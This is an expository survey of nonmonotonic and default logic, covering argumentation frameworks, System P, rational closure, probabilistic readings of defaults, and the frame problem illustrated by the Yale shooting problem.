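Dung also showed that every framework has a preferred extension. If we know q and add the self-defeating default ⊤ : a / ¬a, we lose q in Reiter's logic, but the preferred extension still supports it. He denied that such a theory must contain a mistake. For example, when three people each love the next in a triangle, no stable pairing exists among them, but a couple elsewhere who love each other can still marry. By the same reasoning, the problem with Ann, Bob and Carol affects only the conclusions about their party.

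But the graph does not settle the penguin case. The argument that Tweety flies and the argument that Tweety doesn't rebut each other, so the graph is the same as in the Nixon case. Someone first has to use specificity to remove one of the arrows.

Even when more specific rules take priority, reinstatement can go wrong. Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* discusses Horty's example of Microsoft employees, who tend to be millionaires. New employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, but new employees in department X tend to have at least half a million. For someone new in department X, the rule about the department defeats the rule about new employees. This reinstates the general rule about Microsoft employees, which leads to the implausible conclusion that the newcomer is a millionaire.

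Prakken compares the example of employees' wealth with criminal sentencing. Suppose that theft may be punished by up to six years in prison, that a poor thief should get no more than three, and that anyone who steals during a riot should get more than four. For a poor person who steals during a riot, a sentence between four and six years seems right, so the general six-year limit should apply again. Prakken argues that the cases differ because statistics about a subclass replace statistics about the whole class, while reasons for and against punishment outweigh each other. He would therefore keep reinstatement and add an explicit statement that new employees are exceptions to the general rule about wealth, whichever department they join.

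### Conclusions reached from incompatible sides

Experts also disagree about floating conclusions, which belong to every extension but for incompatible reasons. The usual view is that a sceptical reasoner should accept them, because they hold however the conflict is resolved. Horty (2002) argues in *Skepticism and floating conclusions* that the reasoner need not accept them.

In Horty's example, a man's parents have half a million dollars each and will both die within a month. He can reserve a yacht with a large deposit, which he will lose unless he inherits half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable. Default logic gives two extensions, one for each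 letter. The man inherits half a million in both, so sceptical inference supports paying the deposit.

Horty would not pay the deposit. Since one of the siblings must be wrong, it is easy to imagine that both are, and then the man may inherit nothing. Most people Horty told about the case shared his suspicion, though he did no formal survey. He argues that accepting a floating conclusion means assuming that one of the extensions is correct, which a sceptic need not do. Suppose, for example, that Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. If people tend to live where they work and where their spouses live, one extension puts her in College Park and the other puts her in Alexandria, but the couple may well have settled in Washington, within easy reach of both.

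Prakken replies with the case of Brygt Rykkje, who was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name. He is probably Dutch or Norwegian, and both peoples like ice skating, so we can conclude that he likes it without deciding which he is. Generalisations about birthplaces and names can conflict in one case without giving us reason to doubt either. But if one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, each gives us a reason to distrust the other, and we should not conclude that the suspect killed the victim. Prakken represents this by treating a contradiction between two witnesses as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason not to rely on either of them.

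Horty had warned against "wishful formalization", adjusting the premises until the logic gives the desired answer. Prakken's defeater avoids this charge only if it expresses a general principle about testimony, and a rough calculation suggests the principle needs a qualification. Suppose each sibling is right 99 times in 100 and their mistakes are independent. Given that they can't both be right, the chance that one of them is right is 0.0198/0.0199, or about 99.5 per cent. That is slightly more than the 99 per cent we would give the brother's letter by itself. The man should lose confidence only if the conflict suggests a common source of error, such as parents who told each child a different story. Prakken suspects that readers of the example have something like this in mind.

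### Arguments that are neither accepted nor rejected

A related disagreement concerns arguments neither accepted nor refuted. In Prakken's example, Dixon is a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. As before, the rules about Quakers and Republicans conflict over whether he is a pacifist. Suppose also that people in Chicago tend to own guns, that pacifists tend not to, and that the rule about pacifists is stronger than the rule about Chicago. The question is whether to conclude that Dixon owns a gun.

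Horty, Thomason and Touretzky designed a sceptical system that accepts the inference from Chicago. It builds arguments step by step and discards any argument opposed by an equally strong one. It discards the argument that Dixon is a pacifist at once, which leaves nothing to oppose the inference from Chicago. Theorists call this *ambiguity blocking*, because uncertainty about one question doesn't spread to the next. Touretzky and colleagues expected such systems to be simpler and faster than those that generate several extensions.

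On the other view, *ambiguity propagating*, we should leave the question open, because Dixon may be a pacifist, and if he is, he probably has no gun. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called arguments like the one from pacifism *zombies*, because we can't accept them but they can still undermine other arguments. Dung's definitions give the same result. Every argument about Dixon has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty, and the preferred extensions differ on whether he has a gun.

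Prakken calls ambiguity blocking self-defeating here, because a policy meant to be especially cautious yields a conclusion that a less cautious policy withholds. This seems right for Dixon, but Prakken accepts blocking in another case. One spy reports that the enemy has retreated to the mountains, and another that it has retreated to the forest. By default the mountains are safe, unless the enemy is there. Prakken reasons that the reports undercut each other, which leaves the default unopposed, so we may conclude that the mountains are safe. Sending troops there on these grounds would be a strange risk, since a spy has just reported that the enemy is there.

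### What a new default costs

Defaults were appealing partly because they were *modular*, meaning that an author could add a rule without rereading the old ones. Specificity preserves this wherever one class clearly contains another. If a program records that emus are birds and can compare classes, its author can add that emus don't fly and change nothing else. This covers much ordinary classification, but it doesn't help with Nixon, Bill or George, who belong to classes that merely overlap.

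With explicit priorities, the author doesn't have to reword old rules, but must rank each new rule against any older rule it might conflict with. Most pairs of rules will never conflict, but as Bill's nickname shows, it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. The experts who wrote the rules may also rank them differently. Doyle treats each default as a preference among possible sets of conclusions, so combining defaults resembles combining voters' preferences. Well-known negative results about group decisions made him doubt that any universal method for combining defaults exists.

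Argument systems do better in one respect. New arguments and attacks can change which old arguments we accept without anyone editing the old ones, and with preferred extensions a faulty default needn't block unrelated conclusions. But someone still has to supply the undercutting defeaters and decide which arguments are stronger. Prakken thinks the right way to do this depends on whether the subject is statistical, moral or legal, and that principles of default reasoning are heuristics, which a single counterexample doesn't refute. If he is right, a program needs information about what kind of rule it is applying before it can combine that rule with others, and people have to write that information down too. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues wrote that researchers arguably still did not know how to fully represent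 and reason with the statements that birds normally fly and penguins normally do not.

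## Normality, probability and the rules of default inference

How to settle a conflict between defaults depends partly on what the defaults mean. "Birds fly" might mean that most birds fly, that nearly all do, or that normal ones do.

Linguists call such sentences *generics*, and the proportion of cases that fit a generic doesn't explain whether it is true. About nine in ten Canadians are right-handed, yet "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false. "Mallards lay eggs" sounds true, although only adult females do, and they make up fewer than half of all mallards. Normality explains why the Canadian sentence sounds false, because left-handed Canadians are normal too. It does less well with the mallard sentence, because males are normal mallards and lay no eggs.

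A true generic also doesn't always support an inference. "Mallards lay eggs" is true, but we shouldn't expect eggs from a bird we know only to be a mallard. Yet it is reasonable to put out right-handed scissors for a visitor if we know only that he is Canadian, even though the generic "Canadians are right-handed" seems false. A reasoner needs to know when she may draw a conclusion, and logicians could study that without first settling what generics mean.

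### The rules of System P

Dov Gabbay suggested comparing nonmonotonic logics by the general rules their inferences obey, and asked which rules a system must satisfy to count as a logic. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor extended his answer in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). Their symbol for "if α, normally β", written here as α ∣∼ β, means that someone who knows α is willing to jump to the conclusion β.

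The word "normally" has to connect two statements. A bird is normally either not a penguin or able to fly, because most birds aren't penguins, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally fly. McCarthy's abnormality predicate doesn't distinguish these two claims, because "if it is a penguin and not abnormal, it flies" is logically equivalent to "if it is not abnormal, then it is not a penguin or it flies". Kraus and colleagues point out that the user of circumscription has to distinguish them by setting priorities.

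Their central set of rules is *System P*:

- *Reflexivity*: α ∣∼ α. We may conclude what we already know.
- *Left Logical Equivalence*: if α and β are logically equivalent and α ∣∼ γ, then β ∣∼ γ. Rewording the premises changes nothing.
- *Right Weakening*: if γ ∣∼ α and α entails β, then γ ∣∼ β. We may conclude whatever follows logically from a conclusion.
- *Cut*: if α ∣∼ β and α ∧ β ∣∼ γ, then α ∣∼ γ. We may use a conclusion as a premise for further conclusions.
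- *Cautious Monotony*: if α ∣∼ β and α ∣∼ γ, then α ∧ β ∣∼ γ. Learning something we already expected doesn't remove our other conclusions.
- *Or*: if α ∣∼ γ and β ∣∼ γ, then α ∨ β ∣∼ γ. If each of two facts would support a conclusion, so does knowing that at least one of them holds.

Kraus and colleagues defend Cut and Cautious Monotony with an example about a racehorse called Fireball. If we expect rain tonight, and expect Fireball to win if it rains, then by Cut we expect Fireball to win. If we expect both rain and a win for Fireball, then by Cautious Monotony we still expect Fireball to win after the rain begins. Reiter's logic breaks the rule Or. Given the defaults that birds fly and that bats fly, we can't use it to conclude that an animal flies if we know only that the animal is a bird or a bat.

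The Or rule is less secure if α ∣∼ γ means "if α is all I know, I may suppose γ". For example, a sealed envelope may contain a cheque. If I know that it does, or know that it doesn't, someone has probably opened it. But I always know that it either does or doesn't, and that is no reason to think anyone has opened it. Kraus and colleagues reply that the premises should then include the words "I know", which blocks the inference.

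The six rules also imply a rule called *And*: if α ∣∼ β and α ∣∼ γ, then α ∣∼ β ∧ γ. This rule is another reason not to treat every true generic as a default. "Mallards lay eggs" and "mallards have green heads" are both true, but no mallard both lays eggs and has a green head, because only the males have green heads.

System P leaves out *Contraposition*, which would turn α ∣∼ β into ¬β ∣∼ ¬α. This rule can fail, since Americans normally live outside Alaska, but people who live in Alaska are normally American. Contraposition would also bring back full monotonicity. From α ∣∼ γ it gives ¬γ ∣∼ ¬α. Right Weakening then gives ¬γ ∣∼ ¬(α ∧ β), and a second Contraposition gives α ∧ β ∣∼ γ for any β. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, nevertheless take Contraposition as basic. A logic that does so has to give up Right Weakening or Left Logical Equivalence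 to remain nonmonotonic.

### A conclusion lost by confirming another

Sceptical inference in Reiter's logic obeys Cut but not Cautious Monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two normal defaults and no facts:

⊤ : p / p
p ∨ q : ¬p / ¬p

The upper default gives p, and p ∨ q follows from p. The lower default then can't apply, because its justification contradicts p. We can't begin with the lower default either, since only p yields its prerequisite. The theory therefore has one extension, which contains p and p ∨ q.

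Suppose we learn that p ∨ q, which we had already concluded, is true. We can then begin with the lower default and conclude ¬p, which blocks the upper one. This produces another extension, so p no longer belongs to every extension. A program that saved its conclusions as lemmas could get different answers depending on which ones it had saved.

### Ordering situations by normality

Kraus and colleagues also gave System P a semantics. A *preferential model* is a set of states, each describing a way the world might be, together with an ordering in which some states are more normal than others. In such a model, α ∣∼ β holds if β is true in all the most normal states in which α is true. They proved that a set of conditionals obeys the six rules exactly when some preferential model produces it. (In infinite models, every state in which α is true must either be one of the most normal such states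 or have one of them below it.)

The rules of System P settle the penguin case without priorities. Let the defaults be bird ∣∼ flies, penguin ∣∼ bird and penguin ∣∼ ¬flies. Applying Cautious Monotony to the two penguin defaults gives penguin ∧ bird ∣∼ ¬flies. Deriving penguin ∧ bird ∣∼ flies from bird ∣∼ flies would require full monotonicity, which System P lacks.

The rules also imply that birds are normally not penguins. Suppose one of the most normal birds were a penguin. The most normal penguins are birds, so none could be more normal than this one. It would then be among the most normal penguins and wouldn't fly, but the most normal birds all fly. Specificity therefore follows from the general rules and doesn't have to be added separately.

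### Irrelevant facts

System P is too weak because a conclusion follows in it only if it holds in every preferential model of the defaults. Given that Quakers are normally pacifists, we would like to conclude that Quakers with jobs are normally pacifists, since nothing suggests that having a job matters. But this doesn't follow, because in some models the most normal Quakers don't have jobs and the Quakers with jobs are not pacifists. Real people have many properties that the defaults don't mention, and a reasoner who used only System P could no longer draw the default conclusion about someone once she learned one of them.

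Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), argued that reasonable inference should also obey *Rational Monotony*:

If α ∣∼ γ, and it is not the case that α ∣∼ ¬β, then α ∧ β ∣∼ γ.

Under this rule, we keep a conclusion after learning β unless we had expected β to be false. The rule alone doesn't help with the Quaker example, however, because we could satisfy it by concluding that Quakers are normally not workers. The corresponding models arrange all states in levels, from most to least normal, and the conclusions that hold in all these models are exactly those of System P.

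Lehmann and Magidor therefore selected one such model for each set of defaults, in which every situation is as normal as the defaults allow. The resulting conclusions form the *rational closure*. To compute it, we turn each default φ ∣∼ ψ into the ordinary implication φ → ψ. A sentence has rank 0 if it is consistent with all these implications together. We then discard the defaults whose condition φ has rank 0. Of the remaining sentences, those consistent with the implications that are left have rank 1, and so on. We conclude β from α if α ∧ β has a lower rank than α ∧ ¬β.

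Take four defaults, each read as an implication: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. "It is a bird" is consistent with all four, so it has rank 0. "It is a penguin" is not, because together they imply that a penguin both flies and doesn't fly. We discard "birds fly" and "birds have wings", and "it is a penguin" is consistent with the two that remain, so it has rank 1.

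| Question | Rank if yes | Rank if no | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a green bird fly? | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Does a black penguin fly? | 2 | 1 | No |
| Does a penguin have wings? | 1 | 1 | None |

The colours make no difference, as we wanted. With the same method, we can conclude that working Quakers are pacifists, but not whether Nixon was a pacifist. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the basic form of entailment for such defaults, though not the only acceptable one.

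An added default can still have side effects. If we add "rich people are normally Republicans" to the defaults about Quakers and Republicans, the system also concludes that Quakers are normally not rich, even though the new default doesn't mention Quakers. Lehmann and Magidor call this conclusion "perhaps more debatable".

### The drowning problem

The last line of the table shows the *drowning problem*. Penguins are exceptional in one respect, so they lose all the other usual properties of birds. We used the default about wings only at rank 0, and no penguin has that rank.

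Lehmann and Magidor defended this result with the example of Jon, a short Swede. Most Swedes are tall and blond. Rational closure doesn't let us infer that Jon is blond, because short Swedes are exceptional. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, we can add that as a default. But if the logic did let us infer that Jon is blond, and half of short Swedes turned out to be dark, we couldn't remove the inference by adding a default that short Swedes are normally not blond, because that default would be false.

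Their point about correcting mistakes is sound, but under this policy whoever writes the defaults would have to state separately that penguins have wings, feathers, beaks and everything else they share with other birds, and do the same for every other exceptional kind. Robert Koons suggests that a bird's inability to fly casts doubt on whether it has strong forelimb muscles, but not on properties causally unconnected with flight. That is plausible, but it requires causal knowledge that the defaults don't contain.

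Lehmann changed his approach in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (1995), distinguishing two readings of a default. On the *prototypical* reading, "Swedes are tall and blond" describes typical Swedes. Jon, a short Swede, is not typical, so we can conclude nothing about him from the default. On the *presumptive* reading, we presume of any Swede that he is tall, and separately that he is blond, unless there is evidence to the contrary. We therefore still presume that Jon is blond after learning that he is short. Lehmann held that rational closure correctly represents the prototypical reading but that default logic was meant to represent the presumptive one.

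For the presumptive reading he proposed *lexicographic closure*, which Salem Benferhat and colleagues had also proposed independently. It compares situations by counting the defaults each one violates, starting with the defaults whose conditions have the highest rank and using lower ranks only to break ties.

| Possible penguin | Violated defaults about penguins | Violated defaults about birds |
|---|---|---|
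| Flightless bird with wings | 0 | 1 |
| Flightless bird without wings | 0 | 2 |
| Flying bird with wings | 1 | 0 |

The flightless bird with wings comes out best, so we conclude that penguins have wings but don't fly.

Counting violated defaults makes the result depend on how the author divides knowledge into sentences, as Lehmann acknowledged. Suppose we expect Anne, Phil and Frank at a party, with one default for each, and then learn that either Frank is staying away or both Anne and Phil are. Under lexicographic closure, it follows that Frank is staying away, since this violates one default instead of two. If the author had written "Anne and Phil will come" as a single default, the alternatives would tie. In a large collection, a belief that two authors had each recorded in different words would count twice.

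### Three composers

Robert Stalnaker objected to Rational Monotony with an example that Strasser and Antonelli (2024) set out in *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. We believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. We give up our beliefs about the two men's nationalities, since both may be Italian or both French, but we still conclude that Satie is French. We no longer conclude that Verdi and Satie have different nationalities, since Verdi may be French.

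Next we learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. We did not expect otherwise, so by Rational Monotony we should still conclude that Satie is French. But now all three composers have the same nationality, and Stalnaker thinks we should no longer conclude which one it is.

A defender of the rule could answer that we should still expect Satie to be French, because making all three French changes one of our original beliefs, while making them all Italian changes two. This works only if the original beliefs were about equally firm. Someone who was much surer about Verdi than about the others might expect all three to be Italian, but then she should have concluded from the first discovery that Verdi and Bizet were Italian. The example is therefore most damaging to the rule when we cannot compare the firmness of the original beliefs, which is common when people remember facts without remembering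 how well supported they are.

Rott (2004) argues in *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation* that several other cherished principles also fail for common-sense reasoning, and traces the failure to a problem in the theory of rational choice. The rules of System P have fared better as descriptions of how people reason in most of the experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews.

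### More likely than not

Critics of these logics would replace them with probability. The simplest way is to read α ∣∼ β as "given α, β is more likely than not", but this reading violates Cut.

Suppose "normally" means "with probability above 1/2". Of twelve vegans, nine are environmentalists. Six of those nine avoid palm oil, and none of the other three does. Vegans are then normally environmentalists (probability 3/4), and vegan environmentalists normally avoid palm oil (probability 2/3). By Cut, vegans should normally avoid palm oil, but only six of the twelve do, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and not above it.

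Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed probability threshold below certainty breaks both Cut and Cautious Monotony. They also accept that someone might reject Cut because each step of an argument adds some risk. In System P, however, a conclusion at the end of a long chain of inferences is as secure as the premises.

In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Adams found a probabilistic reading that does obey the rules, and Judea Pearl later brought it into AI. A set of defaults entails α ∣∼ β if we can make the probability of β given α as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the defaults close enough to 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that P(β | α) ≥ 1 − ε whenever every default φ ∣∼ ψ in the set has P(ψ | φ) ≥ 1 − δ. Cut passes this test, because

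P(γ | α) ≥ P(β | α) × P(γ | α ∧ β) ≥ (1 − δ)² ≥ 1 − 2δ

and we can choose δ = ε/2. The inferences that pass are exactly those of System P, although Adams began with probabilities and Kraus and colleagues with an ordering of states.

Adams's guarantee applies only if we can make the defaults as reliable as we like, but real defaults have a fixed reliability. If each step in a chain has a 99 per cent probability of being correct given the earlier ones, the chance that all of a hundred steps are correct is about 37 per cent. This version of probability therefore gives a system less assurance as its arguments get longer.

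Benferhat and colleagues showed in 1999 that "more likely than not" does obey System P if every possible situation is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meet this condition, since 0.6 exceeds 0.3 + 0.1 and 0.3 exceeds 0.1. The condition rarely holds when there are many similar possibilities, and a fair lottery is about as far from meeting it as possible.

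### The lottery and the zookeeper

In the million-ticket lottery that illustrated collective defeat, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but one must win. Philosophers call this the *lottery paradox* because it makes three plausible principles conflict: we may believe whatever is probable enough, we may believe the conjunction of things we believe, and we shouldn't believe contradictions.

System P includes the principle about conjunctions as the rule And. If there is a default for each of a million tickets that it normally loses, and one ticket wins, it follows that the lottery can't take place. Adams's reading also rules out this set of defaults, because at least one ticket must have a chance of winning of one in a million or better, so the probabilities of losing can't all come arbitrarily close to 1.

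Someone who thinks in terms of normality can deny that a lottery ticket normally loses. Losing is very likely, but a winning ticket isn't abnormal, just as a left-handed Canadian isn't. This response gives up some very reliable predictions. Someone who thinks in terms of probability can keep all the probabilities and deny that we should believe conjunctions of probable statements, but this gives up ordinary logical reasoning from what we believe.

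Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, argues that the same trouble arises with ordinary defaults. He counts a statement as an agent's belief if the agent is willing to use it as a step in planning what to do. He calls a reasoner *recollective* if it can list its past default conclusions and tell which of them it still believes, and *Socratic* if it believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false. Both properties seem desirable in an agent that has to learn from its mistakes, but he proves that no agent with both can be consistent. Such an agent believes each of the conclusions it still holds, B₁ to Bₙ, and also believes ¬(B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ).

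His example is a zookeeper with 1,000 birds, all recorded as healthy. The zookeeper won't leave any cage open, because he reasonably believes of each bird that it can fly. He also reasonably believes that some of the birds are ill and can't fly, so he worries when the vet is late.

Adding that some bird doesn't fly also causes problems for the earlier logics. If we circumscribe the birds that don't fly, we can't conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety may be the exception. We also conclude that there is exactly one exception, although we never stated that. If a default theory lists all the birds in a zoo and includes the fact that one of them can't fly, without identifying it, each extension makes a different bird the exception, and sceptical inference reaches no conclusion about any particular bird. In McDermott and Doyle's logic, it is a contradiction to say that a bird meets the conditions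 of the default but doesn't fly.

Perlis concluded that common-sense reasoners have to tolerate some inconsistency and repair it when it matters. Jane Terry Nutter preferred to mark default conclusions as tentative, so that they never become plain beliefs. Perlis replied that an agent who acts on a conclusion treats it as true, even if it is marked as tentative.

The zookeeper's beliefs are consistent if they are expressed as probabilities. If each bird has a 99.9 per cent chance of being able to fly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one can't is about 63 per cent. He can lock every cage because each bird can probably fly, and still worry about needing a vet because at least one probably can't. This is a strong argument for using probabilities when an agent has to weigh many uncertain conclusions at once.

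But probability theory alone doesn't determine which facts are irrelevant. If 99 per cent of Quakers are pacifists and workers make up no more than 1 per cent of Quakers, it is possible that no working Quaker is a pacifist. To rule this out, we have to assume independence, or something like it. Pearl's solution, *system Z* (1990), started from the near-certainty reading and turned out to be equivalent to rational closure, so it has the drowning problem too.

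Lehmann and Magidor conceded that probably no single definition of what a set of defaults entails would suit every subject. They valued the simplicity of their conditionals, since only an expert can choose abnormality predicates or write Reiter's defaults so that they interact correctly. But they expected useful collections of conditionals to be very large, because in their approach the way to get almost any missing conclusion is to add another conditional. They left open where these conditionals would come from, but suggested that some might come from causal knowledge and others from statistics or the conventions of speech.

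## What stays the same when something happens

The defaults about birds, Quakers and composers concern a world in which nothing happens. Someone making a plan has to predict what each action will change and what it will leave unchanged. Researchers expected nonmonotonic logic to be especially good at the second task, because most actions leave most things as they were.

### The situation calculus

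McCarthy introduced a language for such predictions, the *situation calculus*, in 1963, and he and Hayes applied it to planning in their 1969 paper. A *situation* is the state of the whole world at a moment, and a *fluent* is a fact that can be true in one situation and false in another. Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s. Result(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s. The rest of the language is ordinary first-order logic.

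The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with painting and moving. In a simplified version, we can paint a chair blue or move it to the garden:

∀s Holds(Blue, Result(Paint, s))
∀s Holds(InGarden, Result(Move, s))

If we paint the chair and then move it, we expect a blue chair in the garden. We can derive that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because the axioms leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour. To rule that out, we need a *frame axiom*:

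∀s (Holds(Blue, s) → Holds(Blue, Result(Move, s)))

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem when they tried to prove that someone can make a telephone call by looking up a number and dialling it. Their first axioms left open whether looking up the number would make the telephone disappear, as Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*.

With 100 actions and 100 fluents, there are 10,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, 200 axioms describe what the actions do and 9,800 describe what they don't do. The *frame problem* is the problem of saying what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. (The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett later used the name for a wider problem about relevance.)

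### One default in place of thousands

The hoped-for solution was a single default, the *common-sense law of inertia*: an action leaves a fact as it was unless there is reason to think otherwise. McCarthy wrote it with his abnormality predicate:

∀f ∀a ∀s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s)))

Here ab(f, a, s) means that action a is abnormal with respect to fluent f in situation s, so f may stop being true. We then minimise ab and let Holds vary. One sentence replaces all the frame axioms, and someone who adds an action only has to describe what it changes.

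According to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), many researchers in the early 1980s believed that a nonmonotonic logic would solve the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott observed in 1986 that hardly anyone had tested whether these logics gave the expected answers on a practical problem. They chose temporal prediction as their test because people have strong intuitions about the right answer.

### The Yale shooting problem

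A man (later writers called him Fred) is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, formalized this story with four axioms. The version here uses ¬Alive in place of their separate fluent Dead.

1. Holds(Alive, S₀)
2. ∀s Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
3. ∀s (Holds(Loaded, s) → ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s)))
4. The law of inertia, as above

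Fred is alive at the start, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills him. No axiom mentions waiting, because waiting isn't supposed to change anything. Let S₁ be the situation after loading, S₂ the one after waiting and S₃ the one after shooting. The axioms have two minimal models.

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
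| S₁, after loading | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| Abnormality in the sequence | ab(Alive, Shoot, S₂) | ab(Loaded, Wait, S₁) |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is absurd, but the model has only one abnormality, the same number as the model in which Fred dies. No model can avoid both abnormalities. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S₁. If it is still loaded in S₂, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal with respect to Alive. If it isn't, axiom 4 makes the wait abnormal with respect to Loaded.

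Circumscription lets us infer only what is true in both models, so we can conclude that Fred is alive after the wait, but not that the shot kills him.

Replacing Dead repairs a small flaw in the original. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, noticed that no axiom connected Dead with Alive, so nobody could prove that Fred stopped being alive, even in the intended model. They also dropped the statement in axiom 3 that shooting is abnormal, since this should follow from Fred's death. Without that statement, there is a third minimal model, in which Fred dies during the wait and the shot changes nothing.

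### Why changing the logic did not help

In Reiter's logic, we can keep the four axioms and replace circumscription with a normal default:

⊤ : ¬ab(f, a, s) / ¬ab(f, a, s)

The result depends on which instance we apply first. If we first assume that waiting is normal with respect to Loaded, the gun stays loaded, so axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal and Fred dies. If we first assume that the shot is normal with respect to Alive, axiom 3 implies that the gun wasn't loaded in S₂, so the wait was abnormal and Fred survives. Each order produces an extension, so a sceptical reasoner again can't predict Fred's death.

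McDermott's modal logic gives two corresponding fixed points. Hanks and McDermott also replaced the situation calculus with a different formalism for time, and found the same problem in all three logics.

In the Nixon diamond, two rules contradict each other, and an author can see the conflict as soon as she learns that Nixon belongs to both groups. Fred's theory has only one default, but two instances of it conflict through an axiom that seems unobjectionable. Axiom 3 implies that if Fred survives a shot, the gun was not loaded. That inference is sensible for someone who has seen Fred survive, but here the reasoner only assumes that he survives and then infers an earlier event that would have saved him.

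### Preferring later changes

Hanks and McDermott noticed that we get the intended model if we assume normality for the earliest action first, then for each later one. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, developed a logic that prefers *chronologically minimal* models, in which abnormality comes as late as possible. Fred's death would come later than the gun's unloading, so Shoham's logic predicts that he dies. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that an author could state the same preference.

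Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with the preference for late changes. It now determined the conclusions, and someone had to justify it separately for this kind of problem. Writing it as a circumscription axiom added little. Circumscription no longer offered what had made McCarthy's proposal attractive, a simple method that would minimise the right things in any subject.

Baker and Ginsberg describe a more direct difficulty, the *murder mystery*, which resembles an example by Henry Kautz. Fred is alive, and we don't know whether the gun is loaded. Someone shoots at him and then waits, and by the end of the wait Fred is dead. We would conclude that the gun was loaded and that the shot killed him. But the preference for late changes implies that Fred survived the shot and died during the wait.

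Preferring early changes doesn't solve the mystery either. It places Fred's death at the time of the shot, but it doesn't imply that the gun was loaded, since an abnormal shot might kill him anyway. Practical problems also require both prediction and explanation, so a program couldn't simply switch from one preference to the other.

### Stating causes

Other researchers, including Lifschitz and Haugh, wrote down what each action causes and added that nothing changes without a cause. They then minimised causes instead of abnormality. The axiom that shooting a loaded gun causes Fred to stop being alive holds whether or not anyone shoots him, so saving Fred no longer removes anything from the list of causes, whereas unloading the gun during the wait would add to it. The gun therefore stays loaded and Fred dies. This approach also solves the murder mystery, because a loaded gun is the only explanation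 that needs no new cause.

Adding a seemingly harmless fluent can produce an unintended solution. Suppose the gun starts unloaded, and we add a fluent Dead, which is true exactly when Alive is false. We want to conclude that shooting causes Dead to become true. But Baker and Ginsberg point out that causes are also minimised if loading the gun kills Fred. Nobody then ever fires a loaded gun at a living Fred, so shooting doesn't have to cause Dead. This solution has more causes than the intended one, but doesn't include all of the intended one's causes. Circumscription compares sets by inclusion, not by size, so both solutions are minimal.

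Schubert raises a different objection. Suppose a robot drops a cup. We know that fragile things break when dropped, but not whether this cup is fragile, so we should leave open whether it breaks. If we minimise change, or the causal power of actions, we conclude that it doesn't break and therefore isn't fragile.

Baker and Ginsberg's own solution makes abnormality depend on the state of the world, not the history that led to it. They require every consistent combination of facts to occur in some situation, even if nobody reaches it. Fred is therefore alive and the gun loaded in at least one situation, and shooting is abnormal there whatever happens in the story. Letting the gun unload itself doesn't remove that abnormality and adds another. This solution handles both Fred's shooting and the murder mystery, but the user has to supply a complete description of each possible state.

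Stein and Morgenstern (1989) proposed in *Motivated Action Theory* that actions happen only if something motivates them. They counted any change as an action, so the gun stays loaded unless something motivates its unloading.

### Rules that work only forwards

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics they had tested were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. As Lifschitz (2015) points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, they had never tested the default that Reiter himself had proposed for the frame problem in 1980. In the notation used here, it is

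Holds(f, s) : Holds(f, Result(a, s)) / Holds(f, Result(a, s))

If a fact holds and we can consistently assume that it continues to hold, we conclude that it does. This default alone doesn't prevent the anomaly, because if the effect of shooting is written as an ordinary implication, we can still assume that Fred stays alive and infer that the gun was unloaded.

Hudson Turner's approach was to write effects as rules of inference instead. The effect of shooting becomes a default with no justification:

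Holds(Loaded, s) : / ¬Holds(Alive, Result(Shoot, s))

The new rule lets us infer Fred's death from a loaded gun, but not an unloaded gun from his survival. Suppose a guess says that Fred survives. If it also says that the gun is not loaded in S₂, it fails Reiter's test, because nothing lets us derive that statement. If it doesn't, we can derive that the gun is loaded by the inertia default and then that Fred dies by the new rule, which contradicts the guess. Fred therefore dies in the only extension.

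The same restriction makes the theory worse at explanation. If we add the fact that Fred survived, the theory has no extension, because the rules still imply that he died and we can't use them to revise the assumption about the gun. An author who wants to reason from surprising outcomes has to add rules for them.

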